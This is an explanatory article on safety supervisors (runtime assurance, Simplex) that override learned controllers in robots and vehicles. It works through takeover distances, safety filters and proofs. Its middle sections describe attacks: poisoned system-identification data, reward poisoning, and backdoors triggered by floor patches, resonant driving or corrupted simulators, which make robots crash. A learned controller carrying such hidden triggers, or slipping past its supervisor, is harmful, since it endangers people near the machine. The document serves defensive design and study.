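# Safety Supervisors That Take Over from Learned Controllers, and When They Must Do So

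## What is a safety supervisor, and what can it override?

A safety supervisor is a part of a machine's control system that runs alongside the main controller and can take control of the actuators (the motors, brakes or valves) from it. It consists of a monitor that uses measurements to detect when a takeover is needed, a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and a switch that connects one of the two controllers to the machine. Engineers add a supervisor when they want to use a main controller that they cannot fully verify. The first such controllers were complicated hand-written software, but increasingly they are learned controllers, which are trained on data or by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward signal) and whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading their code.

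The wider practice is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a split between a main controller that pursues the task and a separate mechanism that enforces the safety constraints. This mechanism lets the main controller's commands through when they are safe and replaces or modifies them when they are not. Because it does not depend on how the main controller works internally, engineers need not repeat the safety verification each time they change that controller, which is much of its appeal for neural networks. The tutorial also cautions that, although runtime assurance should raise confidence in safety, designers still need some confidence in the main controller.

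### One control cycle

Take a rover driving straight towards a wall. Its computer works in cycles, here ten a second, and every cycle runs in the same order:

1. Sensors measure the rover's distance from the wall and its speed. These two numbers are the state, the description of the plant (the physical system under control) from which its next movement can be predicted.
2. The learned controller computes a command from the state, and perhaps from camera images as well. Suppose that it proposes full throttle.
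3. The monitor checks whether the rover could still stop in time if the learned controller stayed in charge for one more cycle and did its worst.
4. If the rover could, the switch passes the proposal on. Otherwise the switch passes on the command of the fallback controller, which for this rover is to brake as hard as possible until it stands still.
5. The actuators apply whichever command arrives, the rover moves, and the sensors measure again.

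The input is the command that reaches the actuators. Every actuator has a limit, and control software clamps any command beyond it to the nearest one the hardware can carry out. This applies to both the learned controller and the fallback, so the worst command the fallback may have to recover from is full throttle, and the most it can respond with is full braking.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, their survey of robots that learn, that the body and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a sensible target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. A monitor therefore has to assess where the rover will be when the next command takes effect, as well as where it is now.

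The supervisor overrides only the learned controller's commands. It does not retrain the controller, clean its data or change its objective. After a takeover, the controller may keep computing full-throttle commands, but they have no effect on the wheels.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The safe set contains the states that count as harmless. For the rover, these are all the states in which it has not hit the wall, whatever its speed. This test is too permissive for a monitor, because in some of these states it is already too late to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

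The recoverable set leaves such states out because it contains only those from which the fallback controller can keep the plant in the safe set for good. Suppose the rover can brake, and also accelerate, at 1 metre per second squared. From a speed of *v* metres per second it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so at a distance of *d* metres from the wall it is recoverable as long as *v*² ≤ 2*d*. It therefore needs at least 2 metres at 2 metres per second, and 4.5 metres at 3 metres per second. If it is travelling at 3 metres per second only 4 metres from the wall, it will crash even though it is still in the safe set.

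A recoverable set depends on both the fallback and the plant. If the rover brakes at half strength, it needs 4 metres to stop, rather than the 2 it needs at full strength. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve within the actuator limits. For the rover, full braking achieves it. Machines that cannot stop need another safe state to end in. Hobbs and colleagues mention safe circling patterns for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

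The trigger set, which contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, is smaller still. It has to lie inside the recoverable set because the monitor checks the state only once per cycle. Between checks, the rover at 2 metres per second could accelerate at full throttle for a tenth of a second. It would then be 20.5 centimetres closer to the wall and moving at 2.1 metres per second, and it would need 2.205 metres to stop. The supervisor therefore has to take over at about 2.41 metres from the wall, even though the rover is recoverable down to 2 metres.

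*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives the general method and applies it to ground rovers, among other things. The method multiplies the fastest rate at which the worst possible command could bring the plant towards the edge of the recoverable set by the length of a cycle, then shrinks the set by that amount. The supervisor switches as soon as the state lies outside the smaller set. For this rover the method gives 2.40 metres, which is a centimetre short because it treats the worst rate as constant, when that rate grows as the rover speeds up during the cycle.

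These sets have other names in the literature. Mehmood and colleagues call the harmless states "admissible". Hobbs and colleagues call them the constraint set, and use "safe set" for something close to the recoverable set as defined here.

### From software upgrades to neural networks

Engineers first developed the idea so that they could upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running, even if the new software had faults. Factories also needed a safe way to change their control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better way to run an industrial process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to adopt it because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify that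 code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars.

At the time, engineers usually protected a system by running the same software on several computers and taking a majority vote. But the copies share any design errors, and voting creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, but if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

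Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, which lets redundant controllers issue different commands as long as each keeps the plant within its specification. A new, untested controller can then run the plant under observation, with a trusted controller ready to take over. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it, while audience members inserted whatever bugs they liked into the control software. Sha and colleagues say that control could get better but never worse. They give no measurements from these sessions, so the claim rests on the design and on the demonstration having worked.

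In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the method to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha's 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", made the principle widely known. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, interprets it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

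*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct, while a faster program may be too hard to prove correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, regardless of who wrote the fast program.

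Control is harder than sorting in one respect, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's rule is therefore to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. He finds the same thinking in the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary controller based on control laws used in the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the older control laws can stabilise, which serves as the recoverable set.

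Since then, the untrusted component has changed more than the architecture. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted Simplex to security after the Stuxnet worm showed that outside attackers could reach industrial control systems. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of it to neural controllers, including ones trained with reinforcement learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large pretrained models behind current language and vision systems.

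Protection against bugs does not extend to every kind of attack. In the 1995 work, the single-computer pendulum system could handle bugs in the application software, but handling malicious code with full privileges on a machine took three computers, and the attack had to stay within one of them. A learned controller with corrupted training is more like the buggy software than the malicious code. Its commands can be as bad as the actuators allow, but corrupted weights do not by themselves give it access to the supervisor's memory.

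### Switching, filtering and the stop button

A Simplex supervisor is all or nothing: either the learned controller's command goes through, or the fallback's does. A safety filter instead alters the command by as little as it can. In every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem, looking for the permitted command closest to the one that the learned controller proposed. (Hobbs and colleagues use "safety filter" loosely for both designs, and "active set invariance filter" for the one that optimises.)

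To decide what is permitted, many filters use a control barrier function, a number that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the rover, 2*d* − *v*² will do. The filter allows this number to fall, but only at a rate in proportion to its present value, so that the approach to the edge gets slower and slower. Suppose that the designer lets it fall at no more than four times its own value per second, that the rover is moving at 2 metres per second, and that the learned controller keeps proposing full throttle. The two designs then send different commands to the motor:

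| Distance from wall | Switching supervisor | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | full throttle | full throttle |
| 2.5 m | full throttle | coasting |
| 2.4 m | full braking | one fifth of full braking |
| 2.0 m | full braking | full braking |

The factor of four is a design choice, and a smaller factor makes the filter step in earlier. The filter's column assumes that the filter corrects continuously. At ten cycles a second, it would need its own margin.

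To intervene more gently, a filter needs a model good enough to predict how each possible command changes the barrier function, and enough time to solve for a command in every cycle. Because it may choose any command that the actuators allow, the region it can protect may be larger than the recoverable set of one fixed fallback. However, if the learned controller may be corrupted, a filter still lets its proposals influence the motion up to the edge of the protected region, so safety depends on the filter's condition being right every time. After a switch to the fallback, the proposals no longer affect the motion. Designers can also combine the two methods, as Mehmood and colleagues did with a supervisor that switches between controllers but uses barrier functions both to time the switch and to compute the fallback's commands.

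A third arrangement, a person with a stop button, is much slower. If an operator takes a full second to see the danger and press the button while the rover is at full throttle, the response must begin 7 metres from the wall instead of 2.41. The button's function also matters, because if it only cuts the motor, the rover coasts into the wall. Sha and colleagues intend their trusted safety unit for systems that are not fail-safe, meaning that they can do damage when something in them fails.

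The supervised component may also be a person. Sha's example is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Engineers can't verify that a patient will use the button correctly, but the pump must still be safe. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, likewise overrides a human pilot.

### What makes a supervisor resident

A resident supervisor runs on the machine itself in every control cycle and is not trained together with the controller it guards. Even thorough testing before release does not qualify, because it ends before the machine starts work. A monitoring service reached over a radio link does not qualify either, because the link may drop out.

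When the supervisor shares a machine with the untrusted software, that software could interfere with it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple, trusted part, that the trusted part meets its deadlines, and that it keeps working correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. The 1995 report describes how to arrange this on an ordinary computer. Each subsystem runs in its own region of memory, and the safety unit gets a higher priority on the processor so that a runaway program cannot use up the computing time it needs. All communication with the rest of the system goes through the safety unit, perhaps including communication with the sensors and actuators. If the learned controller had a second path to the motor, the supervisor could not override commands sent along it.

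Engineers can also move the trusted part into separate hardware. Sha describes placing it on a programmable chip, so that faults in the operating system can't affect it. Bak (2009) also designs hardware and software together in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*.

Keeping the supervisor out of the training is a separate precaution. If it learned from the same data as the controller, corruption in that data could compromise both, and the supervisor might approve the commands it is there to stop. Reinforcement learning researchers do use similar mechanisms, called shields, to stop a machine from damaging itself or its surroundings while it learns. A shield becomes resident only if it stays in place after training.

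Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures, but a physical failure can change how the plant moves, so that the original design no longer fits it. If the rover loses half its braking power, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but its monitor, still using the old braking figure, would allow full throttle with only 2.5 metres left.

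## How do corrupted data or rewards become dangerous physical behaviour?

If someone alters the measurements engineers use to compute a controller, the controller is wrong from the moment it starts running the real plant. If someone alters the reward signal in reinforcement learning, the controller learns to do the wrong task well. An attacker can also use the data, the rewards or the training simulator to plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Until then, the machine works normally.

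Wrong data and rewards also arise by accident. A miswired or faulty sensor can produce the same numbers an attacker would, and the training algorithm processes both in the same way.

### A controller for the wrong plant

Engineers often describe a plant near its normal operating point with the linear model x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the command. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, and B determines how commands change it. A common controller multiplies the measured state by a fixed gain matrix K, so that u(k) = Kx(k) and the plant follows x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k). The eigenvalues of A + BK determine how much each component of the motion grows or shrinks at each step. If they all have magnitude less than 1, disturbances die out and the system is stable.

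Engineers who do not know A and B can apply test commands, record the states that follow and compute K from the record. Anyone who alters the record can therefore make it fit a different plant. For example, the real plant might have a single state, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), which drifts 20% further from its target at each step if nothing corrects it, while the altered record fits x(k+1) = −0.8x(k) + u(k). The engineers will choose a gain that puts −0.8 + K between −1 and 1, so K lies between −0.2 and 1.8. On the real plant the factor is 1.2 + K, which then lies between 1 and 3, so all of these gains make the real plant unstable. A gain of 0.8 should bring the state to zero in one step according to the altered record, but it doubles the real state at every step.

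Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that the same thing can happen with any number of states. In their construction, the altered record shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount, which is −2 in the example above. Stable eigenvalues lie in a disc 2 units across, so after a shift of 2 or more no gain can stabilise both plants. After a smaller shift, some gains still stabilise both, and the engineers might choose one of them. The attacker needs to see the record but does not need to know A, B or the method for computing K, as long as the engineers will choose a gain that stabilises the plant in the record.

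Digge and colleagues tried this in simulation on a chemical reactor model with four states and a record of 15 steps. The design software found a controller that looked stable, but under that controller the reactor's states grew exponentially. Moderate measurement noise did not change the outcome. However, the altered record also grew exponentially and was far from the true one within a few steps. The engineers would have no clean copy to compare it with, but anyone who knew the reactor's usual range would probably be suspicious. A cautious first trial would also expose the fault, provided something could stop the plant in time.

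A less conspicuous attack has to get past the checks that engineers run on their data. One check searches the linear models that the engineers consider plausible for the one that best predicts each recorded state from the one before, allowing for the expected noise. That model's remaining error is the record's anomaly score. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, worked out which alterations leave this score unchanged whatever the data. Of the alterations they considered, one does so only if it rotates or reflects the noise-scaled state in the same way at every step and turns plausible models into other plausible models.

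The simplest example is reversing the sign of every measurement. The recorded data then match a plant that responds to every command in the opposite direction from the real one, so the engineers compute a gain with the wrong sign, and the controller pushes the real plant away from its target.

Tsuboi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated suspension system. The largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.924 with clean data and 2.674 with poisoned data. The poisoned data left the anomaly score at zero, apart from rounding error. An earlier method that altered the data by a similar amount reached 1.234 but raised the score to about 22,000. Random noise of comparable size left the system stable, at 0.948, which suggests that random errors are much less dangerous than deliberately chosen ones.

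This attacker needs far more knowledge, including the true plant, the design method and the check itself. The attack also assumes that the engineers know nothing in advance about how commands affect the plant. This favours the attacker, since anyone who knows that a rover's throttle moves it forwards would immediately reject the backwards model. Small alterations were not enough. When Tsuboi and colleagues limited the change to about two fifths of its full size, the largest eigenvalue stayed just below 1.

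A sign reversal can easily happen without an attacker. Suppose a technician wires a rover's wheel encoder backwards, and the encoder supplies both position and speed. If the wiring stays that way, the controller works, because the error in the collected data and the error in operation cancel out. The controller becomes dangerous if someone corrects the wiring after the engineers have collected their data.

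### Rewards for the wrong task

Reinforcement learning shifts a controller towards actions that earn more reward, so a fault in the reward can change what the controller does even if all its own measurements are correct. Suppose engineers reward a rover for making fast progress and subtract a large penalty whenever it comes within half a metre of a wall. If the distance sensor used for the penalty reads a metre too long, the penalty never applies, and nothing in the reward discourages the rover from driving into the wall.

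An attacker who wants a particular behaviour has to keep altering rewards while training continues, so it matters how much alteration the attack needs. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied when an attacker can succeed with a total alteration that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so that the average alteration per episode falls towards zero. They studied linear Markov decision processes, which are decision problems where the reward and the chances of reaching each next state are weighted sums of a fixed list of features of the current state and action.

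The test checks whether a false reward function of the same linear form can meet two conditions. It must make the attacker's chosen actions the best ones by a clear margin in every state those actions lead to, and it must leave the reward for those actions unchanged. If such a function exists, the attack requires little tampering, because the attacker has nothing left to alter once the controller has settled on the chosen actions. If none exists, the amount of tampering required grows at least in proportion to the length of training, even when the training algorithm has no defences. The test is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

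An attacker who corrupts the rover's rewards cannot always make it prefer the action the attacker wants. Suppose the reward is a straight-line function of the throttle setting, falling from 0.8 for full braking to 0.4 for full throttle because a wall is near. The attacker can tilt the line so that full braking earns only 0.1 and full throttle still earns 0.4. Full throttle now looks best, and the attacker does not have to alter the reward when the rover chooses it. But no tilt can make coasting, which lies between them, the single best choice, because a straight line never has its single highest point in the middle.

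Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so the team first trained linear approximations. For each task, they collected 100 approximations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacks produced the target behaviour, such as the robot running backwards, in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

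The test predicts well, although about one in ten attacks that it predicted would fail still worked. Its result applies to a particular approximation of the task, and training a new approximation can change that result. A "robust" result covers only one target behaviour and doesn't rule out an attacker who can alter rewards throughout training. Engineers can use the test to get some idea of their exposure, but a "robust" result would be a poor reason to leave out a supervisor.

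### Backdoors in simple controllers

A backdoor is harder to find than an obvious fault, such as a robot running backwards, because the behaviour does not appear in ordinary tests. Controllers much simpler than a large neural network can also contain one. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in two classical types of controller. A PID controller computes its correction from the error, its running total and its rate of change. An LQR controller multiplies the state by gains that minimise a cost function. Both consist of only a few numbers, which engineers often tune on recorded data.

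These backdoors work through resonance. A controlled machine amplifies some rhythms of disturbance more than others, much as a swing responds to pushes at the right interval. Poisoned data can lead to a tuning that is stable and lets the vehicle drive normally, but greatly amplifies one rhythm. The trigger is a movement in that rhythm, such as a nearby car repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

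In simulated cruise control, a backdoored car followed an ordinary car, and the attacker drove ahead of both. The ordinary car copied the attacker's changes of speed, and the backdoored car overreacted and ran into it. When the attacker accelerated by at most 3 metres per second squared, 33% of the runs with a PID controller and 78% of those with an LQR controller ended in a crash. Between 3.5 and 5 metres per second squared, every run crashed. Cars with clean controllers never crashed under the same manoeuvres. Moderate random variation in the acceleration did not change the number of crashes, so the attacker did not have to drive precisely.

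Burbano and colleagues also attacked lane keeping, using road patches that made a car's measured position in the lane oscillate. The backdoored cars crossed the lane marking by 62% of their width with a PID controller and 43% with an LQR controller, while the clean cars did not cross it. The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the disturbance was just strong enough to bring a clean car to the marking.

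They then repeated the cruise-control attack on small robot cars travelling at 1 metre per second. Half of the attacks caused a collision when the leading robot varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, and all of them did when it varied by up to 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second. Clean controllers and backdoored controllers without the trigger had no collisions.

A deliberate search was little better than ordinary driving at exposing the backdoor. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that looks for manoeuvres that make a vehicle crash, for more than 15 hours on each controller. It found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 with the LQR controller. At every step Acero chooses whatever brings the cars closest to a collision, but this attack only works if the gap first becomes safer for a while. A different search might succeed. An engineer with a trustworthy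 model of the car could also calculate how strongly the car amplifies each frequency of oscillation and look for a peak.

Poisoned data can affect the fallback as well as the learned controller. Engineers may well choose a PID or LQR controller as the fallback because it is simple, but even a simple controller is vulnerable if they tune it on the same poisoned records.

### Backdoors in trained robots

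An object can trigger a backdoor in a neural controller that uses a camera. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach a goal using a camera and a laser scanner. A printed patch on the floor then made it turn, stop or drive straight at an obstacle, depending on which behaviour they had planted. An attacker can change the camera image, but the laser readings vary from run to run. Three earlier attack methods worked poorly under these conditions, succeeding in only 21% to 57% of the physical trials with PPO, the main training algorithm.

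Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training steps. Raising this to 15% increased the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 89.4%, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of normal runs, down from 89.1%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to poison fewer steps.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, considered an attacker who publishes a training simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. In the corrupted simulator, a robot that doesn't respond to a trigger as the attacker wants temporarily loses control of its movements and earns less reward, so training favours the attacker's chosen response. They trained a Turtlebot to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and a Fetch robot to carry a ball to a table. On the real robots, the trigger made the Turtlebot accelerate into the other robot and made the Fetch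 robot turn sharply, crash and drop the ball. These hardware runs were demonstrations, and the success rates come from simulation.

| Robot and source | Measured on | Planted response to the trigger | Normal task with backdoor | Normal task without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot3 trained with PPO, Huang and colleagues | hardware | 83.5% | 89.1% success | 91.1% success |
| TurtleBot3 trained with TRPO, a related algorithm, Huang and colleagues | hardware | 76.3% | 90.7% success | 93.4% success |
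| Turtlebot at an intersection, Rathbun and colleagues | simulation | 92.3% | 226.7 points | 238.4 points |
| Fetch carrying a ball, Rathbun and colleagues | simulation | 93.2% | 392.7 points | 441.3 points |

The points are the average total reward per run, so they are comparable only within a task. The Fetch robot's score varied so much that its lower average with the backdoor may be due to chance. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, as long as acting at random is never the best policy, a controller that is optimal in the corrupted simulator always gives the planted response and is still optimal at the normal task.

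Adding safety rules to the training does not remove the problem. In *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems* (2024), Jiang, Liu and Kong attacked a method in which engineers write the goal and safety requirements as a logical formula, such as one requiring a robot always to avoid obstacles and eventually to reach a target. The reward measures how well the robot's path satisfies the formula. The formula shapes the training but does not block any command afterwards. By altering the sensor data and rewards during training, they planted behaviour that broke the safety rule.

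Jiang and colleagues distinguish active backdoors, which an attacker triggers by manipulating the machine's observations, from passive ones, whose trigger is a state that the machine can reach by itself. They report that both kinds caused safety violations in simulated benchmarks but were otherwise hard to notice. With a passive backdoor, the machine can do harm when no attacker is nearby, and it may pass every test that doesn't reach the triggering state.

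### Why a supervisor should assume the worst command

Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller is safe. In the TurtleBot3 trained with PPO, the backdoor lowered the success rate on the normal task by only 2 percentage points. To detect a difference that small by the usual statistical standards, a tester would need a clean controller for comparison and about 3,500 runs of each. Even then, the tester would not learn from the lower success rate that there was a trigger, or what the robot does when it appears. Tests can still catch controllers that fail immediately, such as those computed from the records that Digge and colleagues poisoned.

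Designers can avoid relying on test results by assuming that the learned controller's next command could be anything the actuators permit, however well the controller has behaved so far. The rover's takeover distance of about 2.41 metres at 2 metres per second is already based on this assumption.

Suppose the designer relied instead on tests in which the rover never exceeded half throttle near walls. The monitor would then leave the learned controller in charge until the rover was about 2.30 metres from the wall. If a trigger appears at 2.31 metres and the controller commands full throttle for one cycle, the rover ends up 2.105 metres from the wall, moving at 2.1 metres per second. It needs 2.205 metres to stop at that speed, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 metres per second even under full braking. If the designer had assumed full throttle, the monitor would have taken over only about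 11 centimetres farther from the wall.

The same caution applies to sequences of commands. In the cruise-control attack, the backdoored car's acceleration and braking could each look like ordinary driving, but their timing made them dangerous. A monitor that checked only for unusual commands could have allowed them all. A monitor that checks whether the car can still stop in time can work without identifying why the gap to the car in front is closing, but it needs an assumption about how hard that car might brake.

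## Why can a takeover limit harm whatever the controller has learned?

The proof that a takeover works depends on the plant, the actuator limits and the fallback controller, but not on the learned controller, so corrupting the learned controller's training cannot invalidate the proof. The proof does have other premises, and it covers only the kinds of harm that the designers wrote into the safe set.

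### The containment argument

Suppose for now that the monitor watches the plant continuously and that the switch acts instantly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The plant starts in the recoverable set.
2. While it is inside that set, the learned controller may send any command that the actuators can carry out.
3. The state of a physical plant changes continuously. A rover can't jump from one distance or speed to another, so it has to reach the edge of the recoverable set before it can leave, and the states on the edge are still recoverable.
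4. The supervisor takes over at the edge at the latest.
5. From any recoverable state, the fallback keeps the plant in the safe set for good. That is the definition of a recoverable state.

The plant is safe before the takeover because every recoverable state is also safe, and it is safe afterwards because of step 5. When the rover is moving at 2 metres per second, the edge is 2 metres from the wall. If full braking begins there, the rover stops just as it touches the wall.

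A real supervisor works in cycles, so it has to look one cycle ahead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that predicts what would happen if the learned controller's command applied for one cycle and the fallback took over afterwards. If the prediction includes an unsafe state, the fallback controls the plant for that cycle instead. Either way, a plant that begins the cycle in the recoverable set also ends it there, and the same holds for every later cycle.

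A monitor that checks the proposed command gives the learned controller more freedom than one that assumes the worst command. If the rover is 2.2 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and the learned controller proposes to coast, the monitor can allow it. After a tenth of a second, the rover will be 2 metres from the wall and can still stop. A monitor that assumed full throttle would have taken over at 2.41 metres. Both methods are safe as long as the command that reaches the motor is the one the monitor checked.

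### Why the training does not matter

None of the five steps depends on the training data, the rewards or the network's weights. Step 2 allows every possible sequence of commands, including the one an attacker would choose. Poisoned data or a backdoor can change which commands arrive and when, but the fallback can deal with the result from any recoverable state.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, calls this separation between the proof and the learned controller the architecture's main promise, but warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that separation requires.

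Engineers lose the separation if they build the monitor from the learned controller's own behaviour. Some monitors learn what normal operation looks like from successful runs and raise an alarm when something differs. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that the usual calibration of one such monitor limits false alarms during successful runs but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. After the controller is retrained, even the limit on false alarms may no longer hold, because the new controller's successful runs may look different. The containment proof needs a monitor that compares the state with a recoverable set, which engineers can compute without running the learned controller.

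### An ellipsoid that the fallback never leaves

For the rover, a formula for the stopping distance defines the recoverable set. Plants with more state variables rarely have such a simple formula, so engineers often compute a smaller set that is easier to work with. Abdi and colleagues describe the standard construction for linear plants. In continuous time, the model is

ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a column of numbers giving the plant's state, measured from the point where the plant should come to rest, and ẋ is its rate of change. As in the step-by-step model of the attacks on recorded data, A describes the plant's own motion, B describes the effect of the command u, and K is the controller's fixed gain, in this case the fallback's. With u = Kx, the plant follows ẋ = (A + BK)x.

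The construction adds a symmetric matrix P, which turns the state into a single number, xᵀPx, where xᵀ is x written as a row. Engineers choose P so that this number is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, somewhat like the energy of a swinging pendulum. They also choose K and P together to meet two conditions:

- Under the fallback, the number always falls until the plant reaches the resting point. In matrix terms, (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) is negative definite.
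- In every state where xᵀPx ≤ 1, the plant is within its safety limits and the command Kx is within the actuator limits.

The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, or an ellipse if there are only two state variables. Because xᵀPx cannot rise under the fallback, a plant that is inside the ellipsoid when the fallback takes over stays inside. The ellipsoid can therefore serve as the recoverable set, and the monitor only has to compare xᵀPx with 1. A function that falls in this way is called a Lyapunov function.

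Suppose the rover's fallback has to bring it to a parking spot 1 metre in front of the wall. Let p be its distance beyond the spot in metres and v its speed towards the wall. The fallback command u = −p − v acts like a damped spring that pulls the rover back to the spot, and K is the row (−1, −1). One suitable P gives

xᵀPx = 1.8p² + 1.2pv + 1.2v²

Under the fallback, this number falls at a rate of 1.2(p² + v²). Within the ellipse, the rover never gets more than 0.82 metres beyond the spot, which leaves at least 18 centimetres to the wall. The fallback also never commands more than the available acceleration of 1 metre per second squared there. If the learned controller drives across the spot at 0.91 metres per second, the number reaches 1 and the fallback takes over. The rover rolls on for about half a metre, stops and returns to the spot.

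This ellipse is very cautious. With full braking, the rover could still stop before the wall if it crossed the spot at 1.41 metres per second. The ellipse even excludes a rover standing still 3 metres from the wall, because the spring-like fallback would command twice the acceleration that the motor can provide. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) says that such ellipsoids usually restrict the learned controller more than necessary. Other researchers have enlarged the set by computing which states the plant can reach, but in the larger set the fallback may be able to keep the plant safe but not finish its task.

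For larger plants, engineers find K and P with convex optimisation software. Abdi and colleagues report that designers have used this method for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, look for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the safety limits, and they also set a deadline for recovery. Their condition applies to a controller that works in cycles. If A and B now describe the change over one cycle, it reads

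(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) < (1 − α)P

and it makes xᵀPx fall by more than a fraction α in every cycle. To bring the number down to a quarter of its value within ten cycles, for example, α has to be about 0.13.

### A proof checked by computer

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, particularly about what happens between two measurements. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, turned the containment argument into a general rule at NASA's Langley Research Center. They proved the rule in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In their version, the monitor measures the plant at intervals of at most τ seconds. To use the rule, designers have to prove three things about their own system:

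- At the start, the plant is safe, and it is either in the trigger set or in a state that the fallback can handle.
- If the learned controller runs from a safe state until the monitor's next measurement, the plant is still safe. If it has left the trigger set by then, it is in a state that the fallback can handle.
- From any state that the fallback can handle, the fallback keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs.

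The rule then guarantees that the whole system is safe. Slagel and colleagues applied it to a vehicle that drives towards a wall and must stay a given distance from it. They assumed only that the learned controller's acceleration is positive and never exceeds a fixed limit, so the proof covers any neural network that meets these two conditions. The fallback brakes at a rate equal to that limit. While working on the proof, they found how often the monitor has to take measurements.

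The computer checked a mathematical model of a vehicle moving along a line, so errors in a real vehicle's software or in its braking figures could still cause a crash. Slagel and colleagues leave the difficulties of industrial use to others.

### What the proof assumes

A wrong model of the plant gives a wrong recoverable set, as with the rover that lost half its braking power. Corrupted data can also cause this error if engineers estimate the braking strength from the same records they used to train the controller. They should therefore take the supervisor's model from another source, such as separate brake tests.

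The proof also holds only if disturbances stay within a limit. On a slope that pushes the rover towards the wall at 0.2 metres per second squared, full braking slows it by only 0.8 metres per second squared, so it needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Designers who expect slopes no steeper than this can use the longer distance everywhere. But if the rover meets a slope that pushes at 0.3 metres per second squared, it will hit the wall at about 0.7 metres per second even if full braking starts 2.5 metres away. As *Who Improves the Robot?* notes, the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbances.

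The fallback has to be able to undo whatever the learned controller has done, which can include damage to the fallback's own means of control. Suppose the rover's brakes weaken when they are hot, and a corrupted controller keeps accelerating and braking far from the wall. The distance and speed stay within the trigger set, but the brakes are weak when the fallback takes over. To prevent this, designers have to consider anything that the fallback needs and the learned controller can use up, such as battery charge or cool brakes. They have to either include it in the state or assume its worst value.

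The argument also assumes accurate measurements and timely switching. If the monitor receives a false distance, it may leave the learned controller running after the plant has left the recoverable set. If the takeover comes too late, the plant may already be outside that set.

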